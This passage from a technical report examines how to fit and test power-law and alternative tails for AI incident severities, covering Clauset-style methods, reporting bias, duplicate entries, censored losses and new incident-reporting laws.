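Clauset and colleagues try each observed severity as the threshold, fit alpha to the severities above it, and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted survival functions on a linear scale from 0 to 1. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance. The distance is large when the threshold is too low, because the fit includes data that aren't Pareto, and when it is too high, because few incidents remain and chance variation is greater.

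| Threshold ($ million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at or above it | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Alpha | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| KS distance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

For the ten losses, this method selects a threshold of $3 million. The distances at $2 million and $5 million are large only because several losses are tied at exactly those amounts, so journalists' rounding can affect which threshold is selected.

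In simulations, setting the threshold too low quickly biased the estimate of alpha, while setting it somewhat too high did little harm. The method worked well when about 1,000 or more observations lay above the true threshold, in a test that Clauset and colleagues had deliberately made hard. No AI incident dataset is likely to have that many numerical severities in its tail soon. A cruder alternative, which Hu uses, is to decide in advance what share of the data to treat as the tail.

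The KS distance is also not very sensitive to poor fit among the largest incidents. If the fitted tail gives a 1% chance of exceeding some severity and 3% of the observed exceedances do so, the gap is only 0.02. Clauset and colleagues tried the Anderson–Darling statistic, another measure of distance, but it gave thresholds at least ten times too high. A KS distance weighted toward the extremes gave nearly the same results as the ordinary one.

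### The standard error and what it leaves out

The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about alpha / √k, which is smaller than Gabaix and Ibragimov's error for a fitted line by a factor of √2. It is still large in small samples. An estimate of 1.5 from 20 exceedances has a standard error of 0.34 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.2, which includes both tails with an infinite mean and tails with a finite variance. An exact calculation, which allows for the skewness of the estimate in small samples, gives 0.9 to 2.2. For the same estimate, the interval lies between 1 and 2 only with about 35 exceedances or more.

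The formula treats the threshold as known and assumes that incidents are independent. To include the uncertainty about the threshold, Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap. The analyst draws n incidents at random from the original n, with replacement, and re-estimates both the threshold and alpha. The spread of the alpha estimates over about 1,000 repetitions is a more realistic standard error.

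The difference can be large. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues found a threshold of 12 deaths and a tail index of 1.4, based on 547 attacks. The formula gives a standard error of 0.06, but they report 0.2. They also report the number of attacks above the threshold as 547 plus or minus 1,663, so the data hardly determine where the tail begins. For forest fires, the formula gives a standard error of 0.05, and they report 0.3.

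Aschwanden and Scholkmann also consider the formula only a lower limit on the error. Among their fits over long ranges, the density exponent averaged 1.99 with a spread of 0.30, or 15%, while published errors are typically about 1%. The tail index is one less than the density exponent, so its spread is about 30%. Some of this must reflect real differences between earthquakes, city sizes and other phenomena, so 30% seems too high for the error of a single fit. Their comparison of methods gives more direct evidence. Newman had analyzed 11 of the same phenomena as Clauset and colleagues, and their exponents disagreed significantly for three of them (earthquakes, surnames and website visits).

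### Testing the fit with simulated samples

Maximum likelihood returns an alpha for any data, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. The test estimates how often a true Pareto tail would produce a KS distance at least as large as the observed one.

The analyst simulates many datasets, each with the same number of incidents as the real one. Each simulated incident has probability k / n of coming from the fitted Pareto and is otherwise drawn at random from the real incidents below the threshold. For each simulated dataset, the analyst chooses a new threshold, fits a new alpha and records the KS distance. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose KS distance is larger than that of the real dataset. About 2,500 simulations make the p-value accurate to within 0.01. Clauset and colleagues reject the Pareto if p is 0.1 or less.

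Refitting every simulated dataset matters because a fitted curve lies closer to its own data than the true curve does. Standard KS tables assume the analyst fixed the curve in advance, so they make a fitted Pareto look better than it is. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* offered a table for fitted power laws, but simulation can also account for the choice of threshold.

A high p-value is favorable to the Pareto here, the reverse of how people usually read p-values. It means only that the test found no conflict between the data and the model, which is informative only if the test had enough power, meaning a high enough probability of detecting a wrong model. Clauset and colleagues tested the power-law model on samples drawn from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so even samples from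 the thin-tailed exponential usually passed as a power law.

For example, the largest gap above 2 between the lognormal with a sigma of 1 and the best-fitting Pareto is about 0.05. But one in ten true Pareto samples with 122 exceedances and a fixed threshold has a gap of more than 0.09 by chance alone, so the test would usually miss the difference in a sample of 500 with 122 values above 2. A p-value of 0.6 from 30 incidents is no better as evidence, because almost any smooth, falling curve could have produced it.

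The same pattern appears in the 24 real datasets that Clauset and colleagues tested, all conjectured to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, including all nine with fewer than 300 observations above the threshold. Of the other 15, seven failed. The small datasets probably all passed because the test has low statistical power at that size, though they may happen to follow power laws more closely.

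### Comparing the Pareto with rival tails

A Pareto that passes the test may still fit worse than a rival, so the analyst compares the two with a likelihood-ratio test. For each exceedance, the analyst subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival from the logarithm of its density under the Pareto, then sums the differences. A positive total favors the Pareto over the rival. Both models must cover the same incidents, so the rival has to be fitted above the same threshold.

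The total could be positive or negative by chance, so Clauset and colleagues use Vuong's test, which compares the total with its expected random variation. Here, a low p-value means that the sign can be trusted, and a high one means that the data don't show which model fits better. When they classified simulated samples by the sign alone, they made many mistakes. When they also required a low p-value, the error rate fell to a few per thousand.

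Of the 17 datasets that passed the goodness-of-fit test, Clauset and colleagues rated the evidence for a power law as good in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They rated it as moderate in ten, where the power law fits but other models do too. A power law with an exponential cut-off fit the remaining six better than a pure power law. The cut-off multiplies the density by exp(−λx), which makes very large values much rarer.

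Terrorist attacks were among the ten moderate cases. The comparison with the lognormal had a p-value of 0.78, so 547 attacks weren't enough to favor either model. The lognormal was ruled out for only one of the 24 datasets, the sizes of web downloads.

There is a mathematical reason why the lognormal is so hard to exclude. Let y = ln(x / u). Above the threshold, the lognormal density of y is proportional to

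exp(−a × y − y² / (2 sigma²)), where a = (ln u − mu) / sigma²

If sigma grows while a stays fixed, the second term vanishes and the curve becomes a Pareto with alpha equal to a. The best lognormal can therefore match the best Pareto arbitrarily closely. If a program reports that the Pareto beat the lognormal, the cause must be limits on mu and sigma or the way the program searched for them. The stretched exponential also approaches a Pareto as its exponent β goes to zero.

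As a result, the comparison can reject the Pareto in favor of a lognormal, but it can't reject the lognormal in favor of a Pareto unless the analyst has reasons to rule out very large values of sigma. If the data do come from a Pareto distribution, the two fits will probably be nearly tied, and the fitted sigma will be huge. Any claim to have excluded the lognormal therefore depends on the range of sigma allowed.

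The comparison is still useful because it tests for a particular kind of curvature, while the KS test checks for any large gap. For the 122 lognormal values above 2, a likelihood-ratio test that treats the Pareto as a limiting case of the lognormal would have roughly an even chance of detecting the bend at the 5% level, if the threshold was fixed in advance. Its power is higher than the KS test's but still low.

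### Fitting a generalized Pareto instead

Actuaries more often fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). With a positive xi and m = beta / xi, the earlier formula for its survival function becomes

S(y) = (1 + y / m)^(−alpha)

If m equals the threshold u, the GPD is a pure Pareto. For any other value of m, the tail only approaches a power law as severity increases. The GPD therefore has one more parameter than the Pareto, and comparing m with u is a way to test whether the tail is pure Pareto.

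*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) fits this model to the costs of cyber incidents and lets alpha and m vary with the year and with features of the company and event. The printed density has a constant of m / alpha where it should have alpha / m. With the printed formula, the likelihood keeps rising as m increases, so the fit never converges. The paper also assumes a power-law tail, so its estimates of alpha aren't evidence that the tail is a power law.

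The GPD's extra parameter makes the estimate of xi much less precise. The standard error of xi is about (1 + xi) / √k for a GPD and xi / √k for a pure Pareto. When alpha is 1.5, the GPD's error is 2.5 times as large, so matching the Pareto's precision takes about six times as many incidents.

| Exceedances | 95% interval for alpha, Pareto fit | 95% interval for alpha, GPD fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 0.7 upward, with no limit |
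| 50 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| 500 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The intervals assume an alpha estimate of 1.5. With 20 exceedances, the GPD interval for xi includes zero, so the analyst couldn't rule out an exponential tail. The Pareto interval is narrower only because it assumes the tail is exactly Pareto. But the GPD can follow some curvature near the threshold, which may allow a lower threshold and a larger k. Reporting both fits seems best for incident data. If the Pareto gives an alpha of 1.5 and the GPD gives 3, the Pareto interval understates the uncertainty in alpha.

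### A power law "confirmed" by a p-value below 0.001

A recent study of financial losses shows how easy it is to read the goodness-of-fit test backward. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined thefts and other exploits on blockchain systems to judge when operators should be able to freeze funds or halt a network. They analyzed 601 exploits that a freeze or halt might have limited, with total losses of $9.6 billion. They report that the losses follow a power law with an alpha of about 1.33, a KS distance of 0.150 and p < 0.001, and they take these results as confirmation of the power law.

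The meaning of a p-value depends on the null hypothesis used to calculate it. In the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the data come from the fitted power law, so a p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence against the fit. The distance of 0.150 is also evidence against it. With 601 losses from a true Pareto, the distance would exceed 0.04 only about one time in ten, and the chance of it reaching 0.150 is far less than one in a billion.

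Elem and Talmon don't state their null hypothesis. If they had tested an exponential and rejected it, the low p-value would support a heavier tail, though not specifically a power law. But they report the distance and the p-value alongside the power-law fit, which suggests that they tested the power law. They also don't state a threshold. With only 50 exceedances, a distance of 0.150 would have a p-value of about 0.05, so a reader can't interpret the distance without knowing the number of exceedances.

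They also found that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the total, which counts against a pure Pareto over all 601 losses. If 1.33 is the tail index, the top 50 Pareto losses would typically make up only about half of the total, whereas with a lognormal with a sigma of about 2.2 they would make up 80%. If 1.33 is instead the density exponent, the tail index is 0.33, and one or two losses would usually make up most of the total.

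This doesn't rule out a Pareto tail above some higher threshold. It also doesn't undermine the paper's practical conclusion that emergency powers are most valuable against rare, very large exploits, because that conclusion requires only that losses be concentrated in a few exploits. But anyone who used the fitted alpha to estimate the chance of a $10 billion exploit would be relying on a model that the reported test appears to reject.

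### How strict should the test be?

The sharpest dispute over these tests concerns networks. A node's degree is its number of connections, and researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Many had come to regard this as almost universal. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the procedure above to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Since people mean different things by "scale-free", they used several standards:

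| What the network had to satisfy | Share of networks |
|---|---|
| No rival beats the power law, even if the power law fits badly | 46% |
| The goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the power law | 29% |
| It also has at least 50 nodes above the threshold | 19% |
| In addition, no rival wins and the density exponent is between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Nearly every version of the network meets these conditions | 4% |

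The study split complicated networks into simpler versions. A network meets the standard in any of the first four rows only if at least half of its versions do. About 49% of networks met none of the standards. The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive for the rest.

The mix of networks affects these figures. Networks of fungi and slime molds make up 28% of the collection, and none met any standard. Without them, the share of networks that pass the goodness-of-fit test rises from 29% to 40%, but the share in the strictest category rises only from 4% to 5%. The lognormal also had an advantage because it can approximate a Pareto. But Broido and Clauset chose each threshold to suit the power law, which favored the power law in every comparison. Their conclusion that strict power laws are uncommon seems right for this collection.

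Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-free Networks Well Done* that the strict standard is unrealistic. They compare looking for pure power laws in noisy data with expecting Newton's laws to give perfect results despite friction. They prefer the definition that statisticians use for regularly varying tails:

S(x) = ℓ(x) × x^(−alpha)

Here ℓ is a slowly varying function, meaning that ℓ(tx) / ℓ(x) approaches 1 for any fixed t as x grows. A constant ℓ gives a pure Pareto, but ℓ could also be a logarithm. If alpha is 2 and ℓ(x) = ln x, the slope on a Zipf plot is −1.57 at x = 10, −1.86 at 1,000 and −1.93 at a million. With enough data, the strict test would reject this tail because the line bends, even though its tail index is 2. The best-known mechanism for scale-free networks, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many links, also gives a power law that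 is not quite pure.

One study applied three estimators of xi to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each. It classified a network as a power law if all three estimates of xi were above 1/4, which means an alpha below 4. Of the undirected networks, 49% qualified. The study acknowledges that the 1/4 cutoff is arbitrary.

This rule, like the cutoff of 0.3 that Rácz and colleagues suggest for the Hill estimate, is too easy for a lognormal to pass, so it does little to distinguish a Pareto tail from a lognormal one. For the top 1% of a large lognormal sample with a sigma of 2, the Hill estimate is about 0.7. The Moments estimator, another of the three, can return zero or negative values, but here it gives about 0.6.

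Voitalov and colleagues accept a version of this problem and argue that no test can solve it. The function ℓ can take any shape over any finite range, so no finite sample can show whether a tail is regularly varying. In one of their examples, values are uniform between 1 and 2, except for a share f that follow a Pareto tail above 2. If f is 1 in 5,000, a database of 1,600 incidents has a 73% chance of containing no value from the Pareto part. In their opposite example, a power law has an exponential cut-off so far out that a sample shows no sign of it until it has well over 500 observations.

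Other replies looked for a standard between the two. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) warns that standard maximum-likelihood recipes can wrongly reject a power law when observations are correlated. It also tests how the distribution changes with network size, since a finite network can't have an unlimited tail. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) uses an extended Pareto distribution, which adds one specific form of correction that fades at high values. Because that form is fixed, data can still contradict the model.

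### What each standard would mean for AI incidents

Under the strict standard, claiming a Pareto tail for AI incidents would mean that losses above, for example, $1 million follow an exact Pareto law as far as anyone can detect. Refuting this claim usually takes a large dataset. With 50 exceedances and a fixed threshold, the KS distance must exceed about 0.14 for the test to reject at the 10% level. A modest correction of the kind Voitalov and colleagues defend would seldom produce a gap that wide, so their complaint about strictness applies mostly to datasets with thousands of observations. If 50 AI incidents fail the test, the misfit is probably too big to excuse as a harmless impurity.

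Under the looser standard, the claim would be that losses eventually fall off like a power law, with corrections of unknown size. No incident database could confirm or refute that. The estimate of alpha could still describe the observed tail, but it wouldn't justify a forecast far beyond the largest recorded loss, because the correction could still be changing there. Even a correction as mild as ln x makes the probability of exceeding a million twice that of a pure Pareto with the same alpha and the same probability of exceeding 1,000.

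The right standard depends on how the result will be used. An insurer who puts a fitted Pareto into a pricing formula relies on its exact form and so needs the strict test. The insurer should also calculate the price under the best-fitting lognormal. Someone who only wants to argue that a few incidents will dominate total losses doesn't need either definition of a power law. For that argument, comparing the Pareto with an exponential, which can't approximate it, would be a better use of a small dataset.

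## Checking how incidents enter the record

The tests so far assume that the severities in a database are independent draws from one distribution and that an incident's size doesn't affect its chance of entering the record. News-based databases of AI incidents probably violate both assumptions, and some of the violations can produce a straight Zipf plot on their own.

### From a harm to a database entry

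Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Small differences at each filter compound, so an incident with an 80% chance of passing each one has a 26% chance of passing all six, compared with 74% if each chance is 95%. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates is likely to get through, while a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to.

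The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, and 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit stories they happen to read. The OECD's monitor also draws on news articles, so both sources reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database and warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

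In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged these two databases with AIAAIC and identified 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with company filings from before and after the incident. Their labels cover the type of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which organizations were responsible, but not how much harm occurred. The merged collection therefore can't support a tail fit, though it helps show how incidents enter the record.

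### Selective reporting

Suppose severities have a Pareto tail, and the chance that a database records an incident rises as severity to the power d. The density of recorded severities is then proportional to

x^(−alpha − 1) × x^d = x^(−(alpha − d) − 1)

If d is below alpha, this is another Pareto tail, with index alpha − d. When d is 0.5, a true index of 2 becomes 1.5, and a true index of 1.4 becomes 0.9, which wrongly implies an infinite mean. The Zipf plot stays straight, so neither the plot nor a goodness-of-fit test can reveal the problem.

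The chance of being recorded can't exceed 1, so recorded losses follow the true index above the severity at which recording is complete. But there may be too few losses that large to estimate it. If a database records 10% of $1 million losses and d is 0.5, recording becomes complete at $100 million. With a true alpha of 2, only about 1 in 1,300 recorded losses would be that large.

A lognormal stays lognormal under the same kind of selection. Its sigma doesn't change, but mu rises by d × sigma². If sigma is 2 and d is 0.5, the recorded median is 7.4 times the true one.

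Banking provides the closest worked case. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, studied bank losses above $1 million from events such as fraud and system failures. Two vendors had collected them from news reports, court filings and company filings. The model gives each loss a hidden cutoff, below which the loss stays out of the public record. If f(x) is the density of the logarithm of losses and G(x) is the chance that a loss of that size is reported, the density of recorded losses is

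f(x) × G(x) / ∫ f(t) × G(t) dt

They used an S-shaped logistic curve for G and estimated both functions together by maximum likelihood. A $5 million loss had about a 10% chance of being reported, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%. The correction cut the 99th percentile of losses from over $300 million to about $20 million.

Their estimates imply a true alpha of about 1.5. For losses of a few million dollars, the chance of being reported rises roughly as severity to the power 0.7, so the recorded losses in that range would have an apparent alpha of about 0.8. An analyst who ignored this selection might conclude that the mean was infinite.

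This correction can't test whether the tail is Pareto, because the model assumes this. It separates alpha from d only because the logistic curve levels off for large losses. If the chance of being reported rose as a fixed power of severity over the whole range, the distribution of reported severities would depend only on alpha − d. A Zipf plot that steepens to the right could come from a Pareto with reporting that levels off or from a lognormal with no selection.

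*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) fits one power law to articles reporting up to 10 deaths and another to those reporting more, then uses the departure from a single power law to estimate missing events. This estimate assumes that the events themselves follow a single power law, which may not be true.

Estimating the selection without assuming a tail would be better. Mengesha and colleagues treat vehicle crash filings as an authoritative source. An analyst could match those filings to a news-based database and calculate the share of crashes it records at each level of severity. Comparing two news-based databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, is less reliable. The share of one database's large incidents that also appear in the other estimates the other's coverage of large incidents only if the two find incidents independently.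 These two probably share many sources, so their overlap would overstate coverage.

Sometimes the record includes an incident but understates its severity. If the recorded severity is a random fraction of the true severity, and the fraction doesn't depend on the true severity, the tail index stays the same. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) describes how Parnell and Jupp allowed for this kind of understatement when they studied small heating events in the Sun's corona. The index changes if journalists understate large losses by a different proportion from small ones.

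### Pooling different kinds of incident

A mixture of thin-tailed severities can have an exact power-law tail. Suppose each type of incident has exponential severities with its own rate r, so the chance of exceeding x is exp(−r × x). Suppose also that r varies between types according to a gamma distribution, with density proportional to r^(a − 1) × exp(−m × r). Averaging over the types gives

S(x) = ∫ exp(−r × x) × m^a × r^(a − 1) × exp(−m × r) / Γ(a) dr = (1 + x / m)^(−a)

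This is a Lomax distribution, a generalized Pareto with alpha = a. No single type has a power-law tail. The largest incidents come mostly from the types with the lowest rates, so the number of such types determines the tail index.

Even three types of incident can produce a Zipf plot that looks Pareto. Suppose losses within each type are exponentially distributed, and 90% of incidents are chatbot errors with a mean loss of $10,000, 9% are vehicle crashes with a mean of $100,000, and 1% are frauds with a mean of $1 million. The plot's average slope is −1.00 between $10,000 and $100,000 and −1.06 between $100,000 and $1 million. The local slope varies between about −0.7 and −1.3, but a goodness-of-fit test on 1,000 incidents would usually not detect this. The plot drops quickly beyond $1 million, but only about four of the 1,000 incidents would be that large.

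*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises the same question about terrorist attacks. A single power law for all weapons implies that an attack with knives or firearms could cause 10,000 or 100,000 casualties, and the paper asks whether one really could. Even among attacks with explosives, the 40 to 50 deadliest departed from the fitted line, and a power law with a break fit somewhat better (p = 0.07). The paper acknowledges that this may be too few events to judge the tail.

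One check is to fit each incident type separately. If the tails are thin within types and heavy only after pooling, the pooled fit may still describe next year's incidents if the mix of types stays the same. The pooled fit would be a poor guide for an insurer that covers only chatbots, or for anyone forecasting a period with much more fraud.

Differences between incident types can also come from reporting. In one of the bank databases, the estimated 99th percentile loss was $59 million for trading and sales and $10 million for commercial banking. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues could not determine whether the business lines differed in their losses or in how often those losses became public. AI incidents could have the same problem if regulators collect reports of vehicle crashes while most frauds become known only through the press.

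### Growth in use

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often use causes harm. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's data to other companies' products.

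Growth in use can affect severity as well as frequency. By the same estimates, weekly American users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If a fault harms a fixed share of users, the same fault would now harm about seven times as many people. With a Pareto tail and an alpha of 1.5, an incident would then be about 19 times as likely to exceed any given high death or injury count. Alpha stays the same, so its estimate can look stable while forecasts based on it become badly outdated.

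If severities are lognormal, pooling incidents from a period when the median severity was rising makes the tail look heavier. For example, if log severity has a standard deviation of 1 at any given time and the median rises steadily sevenfold over the period, the pooled log severities have a standard deviation of about 1.15.

An analyst can look for such changes by fitting the earlier and later halves of the data separately, or by dividing the number of people harmed by the number of users at the time. Both methods need reliable dates. Allmendinger and colleagues found when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, and for the other 865 they used the date the database gave for the incident.

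### Incidents that share a cause

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Many of these incidents may involve the same systems, and one fault can harm many people in similar ways. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) calls repeated incidents "variants" when they have the same cause, involve the same system and produce similar harms.

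This kind of dependence doesn't necessarily bias alpha, but it makes the usual standard error too small. If 100 exceedances come from 20 faults with five incidents each, and the log severities of incidents from the same fault have a correlation of rho, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4 × rho times the usual one. For an alpha of 1.5, the usual standard error is 0.15, but the actual standard error is 0.26 if rho is 0.5 and 0.34 if rho is 1, the same as for 20 independent incidents.

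The bootstrap described earlier should therefore resample whole faults or systems instead of single incidents. Resampling companies would be safer still if their products share components, but five companies are too few to give a reliable interval. It is also useful to refit the tail without each large company in turn. If alpha moves from 1.2 to 1.8 when Tesla's incidents are left out, the original estimate mostly reflects Tesla's incidents.

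### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident, which adds one enormous value to the tail, or record the harm to each family separately, which adds many ordinary values and no large one. Neither choice is wrong, but we can infer little about incidents counted under one rule from an alpha fitted under the other.

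Accidental duplicates have a more predictable effect. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so coverage that continues for weeks can turn one event into several entries. Large incidents probably attract longer coverage. If the number of entries per event rises as severity to the power d, and each entry carries the full severity, the recorded index again falls to alpha − d. This distortion can continue into the far tail because the number of duplicates has no upper limit, whereas the probability of being recorded can't exceed 1.

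Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot incidents involving self-harm, and the OECD's monitor returned 77 full matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories that combined many cases, three incidents remained, with four people harmed.

Entries that combine many cases can also create huge severities. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found 12 matches for 2025 and estimated that they involved between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. The six entries about individual cases would barely be visible on the same plot.

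Before fitting anything, the analyst should write down a rule for what counts as one incident and remove entries that describe a general pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, along with any later lawsuits and investigations. That seems a sensible default, though it makes long episodes larger. Splitting up the episodes and refitting would show how much the result depends on the rule.

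### Unresolved lawsuits and undisclosed losses

The cost of an incident may stay unknown for years. The bank study excluded estimated losses and unsettled litigation, which makes the remaining figures more reliable. But if the largest claims take longest to settle, excluding unsettled claims makes the tail look thinner than it is.

A loss of at least $30 million is a censored value, meaning that the analyst knows only a lower bound. In the likelihood, a known loss contributes its density, while a censored one contributes the probability of exceeding its lower bound. For a Pareto with threshold u, the estimate becomes

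alpha = (number of known losses) / Σ ln(x / u)

The sum includes the censored losses at their lower bounds. In the earlier example, six losses of at least $3 million gave an alpha of 1.05. Suppose the largest, at $30 million, is only the amount paid so far in a continuing lawsuit. Counting it as censored gives an alpha of 5 / 5.69, or 0.88, while dropping it gives 1.48.

This method assumes that the current lower bound gives no information about the final loss beyond its minimum size. It also needs a lower bound, which a confidential settlement may not provide. Company filings seldom supply the missing amounts, since the companies involved reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. American securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a loss that a small company must report might be too small for Alphabet to have to disclose.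 Whether an amount is missing may therefore depend on the size of the company as well as the size of the loss. An analyst could at least refit the tail with low and high guesses for the missing amounts and report the range of results.

### A ceiling on severity

Population or wealth limits how large real harms can be. The Zipf plot bends down at the right if the largest recorded values come close to this limit. If they are far below it, the data contain almost no information about the limit, though the limit still makes the mean finite.

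Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use extreme value methods when a ceiling exists. For severities between a minimum L and a ceiling H, they replace each severity y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

The new value has no upper limit. With a ceiling of 8 billion people and a minimum of 1,000, one million deaths becomes 1,000,062, so the change is negligible for any plausible AI incident. But 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, and 7.2 billion becomes 18.4 billion. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto to the transformed values, converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculates its mean, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. If the transformed values follow a pure Pareto above L, the shadow mean is

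L + (H − L) × exp(L / H) × (L / H)^alpha × Γ(1 − alpha, L / H)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function.

They prefer this to hard truncation, which discards the part of the distribution above H and rescales the rest, because truncation creates an abrupt cliff at H. The capping described earlier counts every severity above H as exactly H. For an alpha of 0.7, the three methods give these means, as multiples of L:

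| Treatment of the ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 × L | Ceiling of 1,000,000 × L |
|---|---|---|
| Count larger values as H | 24 | 208 |
| Hard truncation | 16 | 145 |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | 21 | 186 |

Taleb and Cirillo state that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, particularly when alpha is below 1. When both use the same alpha, as they do here, truncation gives a lower mean.

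*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to war deaths, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies it to epidemics. For wars with at least 145,000 deaths, the 2015 paper estimates a standard deviation of 308 million, three times the sample standard deviation.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the transformation imposes an arbitrary shape on the tail, and that countless other shapes would give different means. He is right that the data can't determine the shape. In the table, however, the choice of method changes the mean by a factor of at most 1.5, while moving the ceiling changes it by a factor of almost nine. An analyst who reports a shadow mean should therefore give it for several ceilings, including practical ones such as the assets of the company that would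 have to pay.

### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting could reduce some of these problems, but the current laws seem unlikely to produce data for a tail fit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Reports must give the nature and date of the incident but need not quantify the harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that the law covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

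The public won't see the individual reports, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts them from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. A yearly count of incidents above a fixed severity would supply one point on a Zipf plot, but not if it combined deaths with security breaches.

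New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, they will include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Again, none of these is an amount. Both state laws could be short-lived, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

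The EU AI Act covers more systems. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI, and Article 55 requires them from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

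It is less clear whether the delay covers incident reports. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, written before the amendment was adopted, includes incident reporting in the delay. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter. The difference probably matters little, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also delayed. Either way, the reports will go to authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

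To be suitable for tail fitting, a register would need to record deaths, injuries or losses as numbers for every incident above a fixed and fairly low threshold, and update them as claims settle. Some entries would still be incomplete. Paeth and colleagues warn that the companies themselves may not know how many people a system harmed, particularly if nobody kept adequate logs.

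## Judging the tail claims made about AI incidents

Without such a register, nobody appears to have published a Pareto, generalized Pareto or lognormal fit to the deaths, losses or victims of AI incidents, or to data on AI-enabled fraud or AI lawsuits. The two closest attempts used news reports and outage durations, and the other tail claims rest on argument or assumption.

### Why there is no loss sample to fit

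A tail fitted to insurance claims labeled "AI" would cover only cases in which someone had identified AI's role. In a press release on LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial reports AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including crashes blamed on vehicle safety systems, though AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) explains that many AI losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers can't yet track them.

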